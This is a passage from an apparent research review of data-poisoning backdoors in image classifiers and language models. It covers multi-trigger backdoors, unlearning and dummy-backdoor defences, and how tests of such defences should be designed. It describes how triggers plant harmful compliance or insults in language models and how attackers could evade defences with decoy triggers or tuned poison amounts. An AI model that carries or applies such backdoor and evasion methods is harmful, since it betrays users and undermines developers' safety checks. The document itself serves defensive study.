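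An attack that exceeds the limit may still fail, because the guarantee assumes that one poisoned image is enough to change a classifier's vote, when in practice it usually takes more than one.

### Progress on certified defences

Later work has improved the guarantees without changing the basic trade-off. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each training image in several classifiers, according to a fixed plan, and obtains somewhat stronger guarantees. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, splitting the data and voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided the classifiers learn from as few examples as possible. Better guarantees would then have to come mainly from classifiers that need less data.

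In April 2026, *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) described the approach as still the state of the art for certified defence against general poisoning. The paper's method calculates how many labels an attacker must change to alter each classifier's vote, instead of assuming that one is enough. If an attacker needs three votes and each takes 40 changed labels, the prediction can withstand 119 changes, whereas the older calculation would guarantee only two.

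On CIFAR-10, their method withstood up to 26.5% more changed labels with ten classifiers than the older calculation did with 1,000. But it covers only attacks that change labels, not images, so it gives no guarantee against the triggers described here. Another limitation is that the exact calculation applies to idealised, infinitely wide networks.

Splitting the data works poorly when there is little of it. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) applies the method to neural networks that learn from graphs, where attackers can alter both labels and the links between items. The data are so sparse that in practice they can be split into only about ten parts, which gives hardly any usable guarantee against even one poisoned label or link.

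Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, extended the method to language models. They can guarantee that a model will not make a particular harmful tool call even if attackers have changed up to 0.5% of its fine-tuning data. Splitting and voting also reduced the success rate of practical backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%. However, every model in the ensemble has to run for each answer, and Ghitu and Wicker describe the resulting delay as an open problem.

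## Do language models hold several backdoors, and does removing one remove the others?

Language models can hold several backdoors at once, and researchers have planted as many as eight in one model. Removing one sometimes removes others whose triggers the defender doesn't know. This works best when the backdoors produce similar behaviour, and it has failed in some tests where they didn't. In nearly all these experiments, one team designed every backdoor, often with similar triggers, so the results may not hold for backdoors planted by unrelated attackers.

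### Three trigger phrases in one model

In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters on tasks such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative. They inserted each of the phrases "James Bond", "Martin King" and "Paris France" into 150 of the roughly 5,000 training examples and changed those examples' labels. For example, they labelled a favourable review that mentioned James Bond "negative". The poisoning rate was 3% per phrase, whether they used one phrase or all three.

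The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent, first for models with one trigger and then for models with all three.

| Model | James Bond | Martin King | Paris France | Tom Jerry (not a trigger) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 89.5 → 88.2 | 90.1 → 90.2 | 91.7 → 91.5 | 19.9 → 21.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 98.6 → 98.8 | 95.9 → 96.5 | 94.4 → 94.9 | 20.1 → 21.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 89.1 → 89.1 | 90.9 → 92.3 | 91.2 → 90.7 | 18.8 → 18.4 |

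No trigger's ASR changed by more than 1.5 points. The last column covers "Tom Jerry", a phrase nobody had poisoned, so it shows how often the models gave the attacker's label by mistake. They did this about a fifth of the time, so the backdoors account for only 70 to 80 of the 90 or more points of ASR. The error rate hardly depended on the number of backdoors.

All three phrases seem to lead to the same label, which was also the easiest arrangement for the ten image triggers in Li and colleagues' tests. This experiment therefore doesn't show whether phrases with conflicting targets would coexist as well.

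### Similar phrases reinforce one another

A language model represents each word or part of a word as a list of numbers, its embedding, and words that appear in similar contexts tend to have similar embeddings. Sivapiromrat and colleagues trained more models on "James Bond" together with other two-word triggers. In one model, the other triggers, such as "Jim Bar" and "John Land", had embeddings very close to that of "James Bond". In another, the triggers' embeddings were much less similar.

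The full phrase worked about equally well in every model, but incomplete and broken-up versions did not. These are the ASRs for Llama:

| Test input | "James Bond" only | With very similar triggers | With the least similar triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Bond | 86.76 | 88.16 | 88.21 |
| James | 42.73 | 70.90 | 43.00 |
| Bond | 40.76 | 51.81 | 44.81 |
| "James" and "Bond" with 20 words or word parts between them | 43.72 | 86.43 | 45.73 |

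The models in the last column also had extra triggers, yet they responded to partial phrases no more than the model trained on "James Bond" alone. This helps to rule out the amount of poison as the cause. When trained on similar phrases, the model seems to have learned a broader rule, roughly "a name like this one", instead of memorising each phrase separately.

A defender who finds and blocks one phrase would therefore still be exposed to many variants. Unrelated attackers would seldom pick such similar phrases by chance, although they might if they all targeted the names of well-known people.

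The researchers propose retraining only part of the model as a remedy. They compared the weights of a poisoned model with those of a clean one and found the largest differences in the embeddings and the MLP layers, which process each position in the text separately. They reset these parts to their pre-fine-tuning values and retrained them on the same data with the poison removed.

| Part retrained | Share of the model's parameters | Mean ASR |
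|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 90.29% |
| Embeddings | 12.26% | 86.61% |
| Early MLP layers | 49.35% | 34.46% |
| All MLP layers | 65.80% | 26.81% |
| Embeddings and all MLP layers | 78.06% | 22.97% |
| Whole model | 100% | 22.56% |

Retraining 78% of the parameters brought the attack success rate down to about the ordinary error rate. But a developer who has the training data without the poison could fine-tune the original model again, so the method saves some computation without solving the harder problem of finding the poison. It also removes all the backdoors by resetting the weights that hold them, so the result provides little evidence about whether removing one backdoor affects another.

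### An early defence against mixed triggers

*Two Heads are Better than One* (Graf, Liu and Chen, 2024) presents a defence for training sets that contain several kinds of text trigger. The method, Nested Product of Experts, treats a trigger as a shortcut to the label. Four small models learn the shortcuts during training, which makes the main model less likely to learn them.

Let $r$ be the main model's predicted probabilities for a text and $b^1$ to $b^4$ those of the small models. A further small network gives each small model a weight $g^j$ that depends on the text, and the weights add up to 1. The combined prediction is

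$$p = \operatorname{softmax}\Big(\log r + \beta \sum_{j=1}^{4} g^j \log b^j\Big),$$

where $\beta$ sets the influence of the small models and softmax turns the result back into probabilities. Suppose the main model gives the attacker's label a probability of 50% on a poisoned review, while the small models all recognise the trigger and give it 99%. With $\beta = 1$, the combined probability is 99%. The prediction already matches the poisoned label, so training hardly changes the main model. After training, the developer discards the small models.

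The researchers tested this on BERT, an older language model, used here as a classifier. One mixture used a rare word, a fixed sentence and a particular sentence structure as triggers, with a total poisoning rate of 20%. A second mixture added a writing style as a fourth trigger, for a total of 30%. The table gives the ASR over each whole mixture, in percent. The column for one small model refers to an earlier version of the method.

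| Task | Triggers | No defence | One small model | Four small models | Model trained on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 3 | 94.8 | 34.6 | 26.0 | 17.5 |
| Film reviews | 4 | 90.0 | 53.7 | 44.7 | 16.8 |
| Offensive posts | 3 | 98.7 | 3.1 | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| Offensive posts | 4 | 90.8 | 51.1 | 43.6 | 1.0 |
| Types of question | 3 | 100.0 | 14.5 | 11.3 | 3.4 |
| Types of question | 4 | 86.2 | 85.2 | 10.8 | 6.4 |

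Four small models always did better than one, but the results for offensive posts reveal a large gap between single-attack and multi-attack tests. When each of the four triggers was the only one in the training set, its ASR with the defence was at most 1.8%. With all four present, the ASR was 43.6%. Only a third of the triggered test inputs had the style trigger, so even if it had worked every time, it would explain only 33 points. At least one trigger that the defence had stopped on its own must have worked again. (The researchers prepared the small models somewhat differently for tests with the style trigger, which may account for part of the gap.)

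CUBE, one of the older defences in the comparison, removes training texts that form suspicious clusters. On the question task, it cut the ASR of the rare word to 13.1% when that was the only trigger. In the mixture of three triggers, the overall ASR was 99.7%, so the rare word must have worked on more than 98% of the texts that contained it. As with the image defences, the ASR was sometimes lower for the mixture than for a single trigger. With the version that uses one small model, the sentence-structure trigger had an ASR of 87.2% when it was alone, but the three-trigger mixture had an ASR of only 14.5%.

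The defender has to guess which kinds of trigger an attacker might use, because the defence trains each small model in advance on one kind. Without this advance training, the attack success rate (ASR) for three triggers rose from 11.3% to 76.8% on the question task but fell slightly on film reviews.

### Unlearning one of eight backdoors

Newer research on models that generate text has looked for defences that don't depend on guessing the trigger. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted up to eight backdoors in a model, trained it to ignore one trigger, and checked what happened to the others. The eight backdoors came in four pairs:

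- switch to French, or to German
- describe something positive, or something negative
- write "MY NAME IS BOB", or "MY NAME IS ALICE"
- write in capitals, or in lower case

Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu". The researchers cut ordinary web texts after 25 to 50 words, added a trigger, and continued the text with the matching behaviour. They trained two Llama 3 models and two Qwen 3 models on about 51,000 texts, including about 500 (1%) for each backdoor. Two Gaperon models already had backdoors for French and German, so the researchers added only the other six.

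Only the larger Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, learned all eight backdoors well. In each of the other models, the researchers marked one to three backdoors as weakly learned, most often those for letter case. Competition between the backdoors may be the reason, or these behaviours may just be hard to learn. The researchers did not train models with a single backdoor for comparison, so they could not tell which.

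To remove a backdoor, the researchers trained the model on about 20,000 more texts. In 1% of these they inserted the backdoor's trigger but kept the original continuation, so the model learned to ignore the trigger. A control run used the same kind of text without any triggers. In the larger Llama model, every backdoor still worked after the control run, so training on more clean text was not enough to remove them.

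Removing the German backdoor from this model also removed the French one, as did removing either letter-case backdoor. The effect was mostly mutual, since removing a language backdoor also suppressed the letter-case ones. The two fixed-sentence backdoors, however, kept attack success rates close to 100% when the researchers removed backdoors of other kinds, and removing the "BOB" backdoor left the French one almost intact.

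Bouger and colleagues suggest that fixed sentences rely on a broader or more robust mechanism in the model. Fixed sentences may also just be stronger backdoors, because all 500 or so examples teach the same words, while every French example has a different continuation.

The removals did little harm to the larger Llama model's general ability. It scored between 62.1% and 62.7% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, after the removals, compared with 62.8% after the control run.

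### Measuring whether two removals change the model alike

To explain why some backdoors disappear together, the researchers compared the internal changes that different removals cause. They gave the model texts ending in a trigger and recorded the output of each component at the last position, before and after the removal training. The average difference between the two outputs, $\bar d^{(\ell)}$, shows how much the training changed component $\ell$. For two removals $i$ and $j$, they then calculated the Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD):

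$$\mathrm{CASD}_{i,j} = \sum_{\ell} \big|\bar d_i^{(\ell)} - \bar d_j^{(\ell)}\big|.$$

In a hypothetical model with three components, removing the French backdoor changes the components by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3 on texts with the French trigger. If removing the German backdoor changes them by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3 on the same texts, the CASD is 0.1. If removing the "BOB" backdoor changes them by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, the CASD is 0.8. Removing the German backdoor therefore comes much closer to making the changes needed to stop the French one.

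In the real models, the French backdoor stopped working when another removal came close enough to its own in this sense. The ASR stayed high at first and then dropped sharply once the CASD fell below a certain level. Across all backdoors, the rank correlation between CASD and remaining ASR was between 0.88 and 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 in the Gaperon models. (A value of 1 would mean that a larger distance always goes with a higher ASR.)

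This correlation is weaker evidence for a common mechanism than it looks. Once a model stops responding to the French trigger, its internal state on texts with that trigger will resemble that of a model whose French backdoor was removed directly. A small CASD may therefore result from the successful removal rather than cause it. The measure also compares only how much each component changed, so two removals that changed a component by the same amount in opposite directions would have a distance of zero.

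### Planting a backdoor in order to remove it

If removing one backdoor can remove others, a defender could plant a backdoor with a known trigger and then train it away. Bouger and colleagues propose this defence but did not test it. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*.

The backdoors in this study make a model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. The defender first plants a dummy backdoor by training the model on 200 harmful requests that contain the word "BadMagic", each with a harmful answer. Then the defender trains it on 200 such requests with refusals as answers. The second step removes the dummy backdoor and, if the method works, the attacker's backdoor too. A developer can add the dummy examples during the original fine-tuning or apply both steps to a finished model, which took less than nine minutes on one graphics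 processor.

In the main tests, each model had one unknown backdoor, and the attack success rate (ASR) after removal was between 0% and 7%. The researchers also planted three unknown backdoors together, each with a different kind of trigger. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests the models failed to refuse before and after the removal step.

| Trigger in the request | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
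|---|---|---|---|
| Random string of letters | 82.83 → 0.00 | 71.72 → 0.00 | 63.64 → 2.02 |
| Shakespearean style | 95.96 → 3.03 | 89.90 → 4.04 | 87.88 → 2.02 |
| Sentence structure | 65.66 → 0.00 | 56.57 → 0.00 | 60.61 → 1.01 |
| None | 14.14 → 0.00 | 42.42 → 0.00 | 23.23 → 1.01 |

The last row shows that the backdoors in these models were not well hidden. Before the removal, Qwen complied with 42% of harmful requests that had no trigger, compared with 7% to 10% when it had only one unknown backdoor and the dummy. Its general helpfulness score hardly changed, so a developer could have detected the problem by testing refusals but not by testing helpfulness alone.

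The second step trains the model to refuse harmful requests, but refusal training alone doesn't explain the result. On Llama models with one backdoor, ordinary refusal training left ASRs of 58% for the random string, 88% for the Shakespearean style and 24% for the sentence structure, while the dummy method left 1%, 7% and 2%. The researchers did not test the second step without first planting the dummy, so it is unclear whether planting it is necessary or whether training the model to refuse requests with a strange word would be enough.

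The figures for style triggers should also be read with caution, because Iwahana and colleagues count any answer without a typical refusal phrase as a successful attack. They rewrote harmful requests in the style of the Bible and gave them to models whose only backdoor was triggered by a random string or a sentence structure. The models failed to refuse 72% to 86% of the requests, although nobody had trained them on that style. Part of the high ASR for Shakespearean requests may likewise come from the rewriting itself.

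The method worked much less well when the dummy and the attacker's backdoor had different goals. With a dummy that made the model insult the user, the ASR of the harmful-request backdoor fell only from 80% to 62% in Llama and from 83% to 48% in Qwen, and didn't fall in Mistral. The defender therefore has to know what the attacker wants the model to do. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting and removing several dummies with different goals, but have not tried it.

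In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, a defender who planted a new backdoor without the removal step erased only 36% of the backdoors that a model had learned together.

### Merging the attacker's trigger with the defender's

In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, Kim and Lee (2026) have the defender plant backdoors whose behaviour is unrelated to the attacker's. The defender adds four triggers to the training data, each a meaningless pair of letters that leads to a string of random words. Examples of each trigger make up 1% of the data. This is meant to make the model treat the defender's triggers and the attacker's as one general signal to behave abnormally.

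The defender then trains the model to ignore this signal, using 128 clean examples. For an instruction $x$ with the correct answer $y$, let $x_d$ be the same instruction with a defensive trigger and $y_d$ the random words. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{CE}(x, y) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x_d)}{\pi_\theta(y_d \mid x_d)}\right).$$

The first term falls as the model gets better at answering the ordinary instruction. In the second, $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives a particular answer, and $\sigma$ is a function that rises from 0 to 1. This term lowers the loss when the model prefers the correct answer to the random words despite the trigger. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.1.

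The attacker poisoned 20% of the training data to make the model either insult users or refuse to help them. The four triggers were a rare word, a fixed sentence, a sentence structure and the writing style of OpenAI's GPT-4o. In models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the defence reduced the attack success rate from between 36% and 96% to at most 3.7%. After the defence, Qwen 3 8B followed between 77% and 89% of ordinary instructions correctly, compared with 90% for a model trained on clean data.

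Some evidence suggests that the triggers merged. The attacker's and the defender's triggers changed the model's internal state in partly the same directions, with an average overlap of 25% for insults and 37% for refusals. Random directions would overlap by at most about 0.1%. The defender's triggers also sometimes set off the attacker's behaviour.

But adding more defensive triggers eventually made the defence fail. The table shows the ASR, in percent, of the insult backdoor in Qwen 3 1.7B after the defence.

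| Defensive triggers | Rare word | Sentence structure | Fixed sentence | GPT-4o style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 99.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 78.9 | 81.7 | 97.2 | 38.5 |

Kim and Lee think that with six triggers, the model learns to give a special response to anything unusual, including the attacker's trigger. If so, a similar failure might occur when a defender uses four triggers and several attackers add their own. They tested only one attack at a time and left the case of several attackers to future work.

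### Do backdoors share machinery, or were the tests too easy?

If several backdoors work through the same parts of a model, removing them together may be easier than removing them one by one. The most direct evidence for shared parts comes from *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026), which studies language backdoors in the Gaperon models. It compares the ten attention heads (components that carry information between positions in the text) that matter most when a trigger switches the language with the ten that matter most for the output language in ordinary use. Between three and six heads were in both groups, depending on the size of the model. A backdoor for French and one for German could both depend on these shared heads, which would explain why removing one removes the other.

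Removing a backdoor can also damage behaviour that developers want to keep. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, found that the internal direction associated with a backdoor overlaps with directions that a model uses to refuse harmful requests. Editing a model's weights to remove an insult backdoor's direction reduced the backdoor's attack success rate to 5.5%, but raised the share of harmful requests the model answered by 14 percentage points. An edit that protected the refusal directions limited this rise to about 6 points. A removal method that readily affects unknown backdoors might therefore also damage useful behaviour, and general benchmarks may not reveal the damage.

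Removing one backdoor may instead have removed the others because the backdoors in these tests were too similar. All eight main triggers in Bouger and colleagues' study were sequences of three strange words in the middle of ordinary text. A model trained to continue normally after one such sequence may learn to ignore all of them, as the researchers acknowledge. They could have tested this by repeating the removal with three strange words that had never been a trigger. If the backdoors had still disappeared, a learned rule about odd words could explain the result without a shared backdoor mechanism.

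The format of the triggers cannot be the whole explanation, because the fixed-sentence backdoors survived even though their triggers had the same format. In Iwahana and colleagues' tests, the dummy word removed backdoors triggered by a style or a sentence structure, but it often failed to remove those triggered by a random string when the behaviour was different. In these experiments, similar behaviour mattered more than similar triggers.

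Kim and Lee's results don't fit this pattern, because random words are unlike both insults and refusals. Their defence uses four triggers instead of one and directly penalises the abnormal answers. It also applies its triggers to the same kind of ordinary instructions as the attacker does. In Iwahana and colleagues' failed test, the dummy trigger appeared in harmless requests and the attacker's trigger in harmful ones. Any of these differences could explain why removal carried over in one study but not the other.

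Some backdoors probably share mechanisms, but the tests so far make removing them together look easier than it would be in practice. Unrelated attackers may want a model to do quite different things, and their triggers may be less conspicuous than those tested. For example, *LoRAScan* mentions attacks triggered by the topic of a request, and none of these removal experiments included one.

Results from other laboratories may also be less favourable. Kim and colleagues tested BD-VAX, a related defence that plants artificial backdoors in copies of a model to find the components that backdoors use. Across six attacks tested separately, the mean ASR after the defence was 38% in one model and 28% in another, and results varied widely between attacks.

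### Different training stages and independent attackers

The language backdoors in the Gaperon models date from pretraining, while Bouger and colleagues added the other six later. In the 8-billion-parameter model, removing a language backdoor weakened the later backdoor for lower-case writing, and removing the lower-case backdoor weakened both language backdoors. Removing one backdoor can therefore weaken another from a different stage of training. The later training left the older backdoors in place, whereas in image models a new backdoor sometimes erased an old one.

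These models are also the closest thing to a test of several attackers in large-scale pretraining. *Gaperon* (2025) reports that their developers deliberately added 25,600 poisoned texts for each language. In the largest model, with 24 billion parameters, the French trigger worked 99.3% of the time and the German one 99.0%, although the triggers made up only about 0.00005% of the training tokens. Two backdoors can therefore survive together in a model trained on a very large amount of ordinary text.

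But one team designed both backdoors, with the same kind of trigger and behaviour. The team also used about a hundred times as many poisoned texts per backdoor as the 250 documents that were enough to plant one in Souly and colleagues' experiments. No published experiment appears to have poisoned the same large-scale pretraining run with independently designed attacks that have different triggers and goals.

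## How should backdoor defences be tested?

Researchers should test a defence against each attack alone and against several attacks together, with the same settings both times. Most published tests cover attacks only one at a time. They may include a dozen attacks, but each has its own training set and model.

### Current practice

*BackdoorBench* (2024), a large public benchmark for image classifiers, covers 12 attacks and 16 defences at five poisoning rates, on four datasets and four networks. It reports 11,492 evaluations, each pairing one attack with one defence. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) describes how the benchmark had 16 attacks by October 2026 and still used a separate model for each.

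Three recent defences were also tested against each attack separately. *NT-ML* (Huo and Wolter, 2025) trains two models that correct each other. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) describes how to look for the attacked class in a finished model and then retrain the model to resist the backdoor. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) removes training images that resemble a few confirmed examples of poison.

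*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) reports results "against multiple backdoor attacks", but the attacks must have been run separately. There are ten attacks and the default poisoning rate is 10%, so a training set with all of them at that rate would have no clean images left.

| Work | Attacks | Poisoning rate per attack on CIFAR-10 | Several in one training set? |
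|---|---|---|---|
| *BackdoorBench* | 12 | Five different rates | No |
| Huo and Wolter | 6 | 8–10% | No |
| Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues | 6 | 10% | No |
| *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* | 10 | 10% | No |
| Han and colleagues | 7 | 1% | No |
| Alex and colleagues | 7 | 0.05–3% | Yes |
| Li and colleagues | 10 | 0.02–1% | Yes |

Four defence papers are a small sample, but wider surveys suggest that multi-attack tests are rare. Li and colleagues list five earlier studies of multi-trigger attacks. By their count, none combined more than two triggers, and only two of the studies tested any defences. They also released a dataset poisoned with several triggers, so other researchers can run such tests without building every attack themselves.

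In their survey of 183 defence papers, Abad, Krček and colleagues found that over 73% of the defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1k. Researchers almost never tested a defence against an attacker who knew about it. The survey lists the properties it recorded for each paper, which include the attacks and poisoning rates but not whether any attacks shared a training set.

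### Budgets and targets

With seven attacks at 1% each, testing both ways of setting the amount of poison takes only seven extra conditions. The two designs differ only in their single-attack runs, which use 1% poison in one design and 7% in the other.

These extra runs help to explain a failure. If a defence stops an attack alone at both 1% and 7% but not alongside the other six, the variety of attacks is the likely cause. If it already fails against the attack alone at 7%, the amount of poison may be enough to explain the result. (A clean-label attack at 7% would need 3,500 of the 5,000 images in a CIFAR-10 class. In a dataset with small classes, it may be impossible.)

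The test also needs one run where all attacks share a target label and one where each attack has its own, because this choice made a large difference in Li and colleagues' tests. Most recent papers use one fixed target per dataset. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues tried different CIFAR-10 classes as the target, but only one at a time.

### A defender who does not know how many attacks there are

Defenders in practice don't know how many attacks they face, so researchers should fix a defence's settings before choosing how many attacks to include in the test. This matters because a defence's formula can be based on the assumption that there is only one attack.

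The method of Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues is an example. For each class, it calculates the smallest shift in the model's internal representation that would move all the defender's clean images into that class. It then flags a class if the size of its shift is more than two standard deviations below the average. Suppose $k$ of $C$ classes have a backdoor and equally small shifts, while all the clean classes have the same larger shift. The score of an attacked class is then

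$$z = -\sqrt{\frac{C-k}{k}}.$$

With ten classes, each attacked class scores −3 if there is one, −2 if there are two and about −1.5 if there are three. The method needs a score below −2, so it would find a single attacked class but miss two or three. Even if the attacked classes shifted by unequal amounts, the method could not flag two CIFAR-10 classes at once, because at most one of ten numbers can lie more than two standard deviations below their average.

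In the researchers' single-attack tests on CIFAR-10, the attacked class scored between −2.35 and −2.92, so the method found it every time. Testing more attacks one at a time would not have revealed the method's limit. The researchers acknowledge that it assumes only one attacked class, and they leave cases with several for future work.

Han and colleagues' defence may have a similar weakness. By default, it uses 20 confirmed clean images and two confirmed poisoned ones. In a training set with seven attacks, two poisoned examples can represent at most two. The defence might still find the other attacks if its image model represented their images and the two examples similarly enough, but only a multi-attack test would show whether it does.

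At least one test run should also include a few poisoned images in the defender's trusted set. Han and colleagues cite earlier research in which a single poisoned image among 100 trusted ones made a frequency-based detector worse than a random baseline. In the same research, professional inspectors missed over 86% of poisoned images whose labels were correct. If a defender picked 250 random images from a CIFAR-10 training set with the two clean-label attacks that Alex and colleagues used, about 2.6 of them on average would carry one of those triggers, and inspectors with the same error rate would miss more than two.

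### Settings chosen without seeing the answers

A researcher who adjusts a defence until the attack success rate (ASR) falls uses information that a real defender lacks. For adversarial neuron pruning, BackdoorBench chooses the pruning threshold by measuring the ASR on test images. Xu and colleagues replaced this with a rule that doesn't use the ASR and applied the defence to models without a working backdoor. The average loss of clean accuracy rose from 2.49 to 6.44 percentage points.

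Researchers should choose all settings on one dataset with a few attacks, then leave them unchanged for other datasets and other kinds of attack. Alex and colleagues tuned every defence on CIFAR-10 alone, but they used mostly the same attacks on the other datasets, so their results are weaker evidence of how the defences would handle an unfamiliar trigger.

A setting that works on one dataset can also fail on another. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues flag scores below −2 on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, but below −3.5 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. One class in a clean model scored −2.45 on Tiny ImageNet, so a threshold of −2 would have raised a false alarm.

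### An unpoisoned model for comparison

A defence can reduce a model's accuracy even when there is no backdoor to remove. To measure this, Xu and colleagues train a twin of each poisoned model, with the same settings and random seed but almost no poison, and apply the same defence to both. (BackdoorBench doesn't accept a poisoning rate of zero, so they usually poisoned ten images, and they rejected any twin with an ASR of 5% or more.) If $Q$ is clean accuracy and $\mathcal{D}$ is the defence, the cost to the twin is

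$$c_{\text{clean}} = Q(\theta_{\text{twin}}) - Q(\mathcal{D}\,\theta_{\text{twin}}).$$

Eight defences were compared on CIFAR-10 models with a patch backdoor. Seven also reduced the accuracy of the unpoisoned twin, by between 0.13 points (ordinary fine-tuning) and 5.70 points. Two defences reduced the twin's accuracy more than the poisoned model's. The eighth, Anti-Backdoor Learning, made the twin unusable.

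The comparison also exposed an error that made some defences appear to improve the model. For three attacks, BackdoorBench's settings first lower the learning rate after 100 passes through the data, but training stops at 100 passes. The resulting models are less accurate than they could be, so fine-tuning improves them whether or not they have a backdoor.

Three defences raised the twin's accuracy by an average of 1.84 points before Xu and colleagues corrected the schedule for the warping attack, and lowered it by an average of 0.78 points afterwards. Two of the 48 defence papers they read in full had relied on such gains to claim that their method did not reduce accuracy.

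An unpoisoned model also shows how often each trigger works without a backdoor. If a trigger makes such a model give the target label on 20% of inputs, a defence that reduces the attack success rate to 20% may have removed the backdoor completely.

### Attackers who know the defence

An attacker who knows how a defence works can design the poison to avoid it. Alex and colleagues thought this would require too many resources to be practical against BaDLoss.

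But their results suggest a method that needs less compute. The model learns images with the random-noise trigger unusually slowly when there are few of them and unusually quickly when there are many. At some number in between, the model might learn them at about the same speed as clean images, which would hide them from BaDLoss. An attacker could look for that number by training a handful of models, so a test of BaDLoss should include this search.

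An attacker with two triggers can also use one as a decoy. Against the original version of Anti-Backdoor Learning, the attacker could fill the removal quota with examples containing a trigger that the model learns very quickly, so that a second trigger, which the model learns more slowly, survives. Researchers could test this with existing attacks.

Han and colleagues expect that an attacker could weaken their defence by making the poisoned images more varied, so that the confirmed examples no longer resemble the rest. They left this for future work. Several independent attackers might have the same effect without knowing about the defence.

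### What to report

The results should include the ASR for every attack, because very different defences can have the same average. Here are two invented defences tested on a model with four backdoors:

| | Patch | Noise | Stripes | Warping | Mean ASR | Highest ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 9% | 11% | 8% | 12% | 10% | 12% |
| Defence B | 1% | 2% | 36% | 1% | 10% | 36% |

An attacker who planted all four would choose the stripes against defence B and succeed three times as often as against defence A. But if "stopped" means an ASR below 10%, defence B stops three attacks and defence A only two. With a limit of 15%, defence A stops all four. Researchers should therefore set the limit before they see the results and also publish the ASR for each attack.

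Published averages hide similar differences. In Huo and Wolter's CIFAR-10 tests, the mean attack success rate (ASR) was 16.05% after a fine-tuning method called FT-SAM was applied. Five of the six attacks had an ASR below 10%, but the sixth, a clean-label attack, still worked on 81.37% of images.

Estimating the chance that a defence stops every attack requires repeated runs. For each run, testers should select the images to poison again, retrain the model and reapply the defence. If all the attacks fail in seven of ten runs, the best estimate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 35% to 93%. Even if the defence stops every attack in all ten runs, the interval still includes failure rates of up to 31%.

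A model with a low ASR can also still misclassify triggered images. Huo and Wolter report accuracy on these images separately. After their defence, the ASR of an attack that adds reflections to CIFAR-10 images was 3.62%, but the model gave the right label to only 43.67% of the triggered images. They suggest that the reflections make the images hard to recognise. In a model with several backdoors, an image might instead get another attacker's target label, which would not count towards the first attack's ASR.

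Evaluations should report clean accuracy for each class. If accuracy falls by 20 points in one CIFAR-10 class and stays the same in the other nine, overall accuracy falls by only two points. Rare classes are at particular risk. On GTSRB, BaDLoss discarded over half of their clean images.

Defences with the same ASR can remove widely different numbers of clean images. Against one attack on CIFAR-10, the defence of Han and colleagues and an older one, EPIC, both left an ASR of 5%. On average, the newer defence removed about 900 images and EPIC removed about 20,000, or 40% of the training set.

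The report should also state how much clean data the defender had and how much computation the defence needed. Xu and colleagues found that fine-pruning lowered an unpoisoned model's accuracy by 3.79 points when the defender had 1% of the clean data, and by 0.28 points when the defender had all of it.

### A feasible plan for seven attacks

Seven attacks have $2^7 - 1 = 127$ non-empty combinations. Testing each three times would take 381 training sets. This smaller plan covers the main comparisons, with random target labels except where the table says otherwise:

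| Training set | Conditions | Repeats | Training sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| One attack at 1% | 7 | 3 | 21 |
| One attack at 7% | 7 | 3 | 21 |
| Random pairs, 1% per attack | 7 | 3 | 21 |
| Triples, 1% per attack | 7 | 3 | 21 |
| All seven at 1%, same target | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| All seven at 1%, different targets | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 31 | | 107 |

The combined runs get more repeats because they produce the main result. If a defence fails in a third of these runs, three repeats will miss the problem 30% of the time, and ten will miss it less than 2% of the time.

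Seven groups of three cover every pair of the seven attacks once. The researcher numbers the attacks at random and uses the groups 1-2-4, 2-3-5, 3-4-6, 4-5-7, 5-6-1, 6-7-2 and 7-1-3. If two attacks together defeat a defence, one of these runs will contain both. The random pairs then test some of these combinations without a third attack.

For a defence that filters the data and retrains, the plan needs 214 finished models, half without the defence and half with it. Each further defence adds 107, because the undefended models can be used again. These counts exclude the tests with a few poisoned images in the trusted set and the tests with attacks designed to avoid the defence. Both depend on the defence, so they are hard to include in a general plan.

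The plan can still miss many problems. It has only a one-in-three chance of testing a given pair alone and a one-in-five chance of testing a given triple. It leaves out all groups of four, five or six attacks, which make up 63 of the 127 combinations. The runs with all seven attacks may not reveal a problem in a smaller group, because extra attacks sometimes make poison easier to remove, as happened with several defences on Imagenette. The plan also doesn't cover attacks that arrive one after another or kinds of attack outside the seven.

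### Objections

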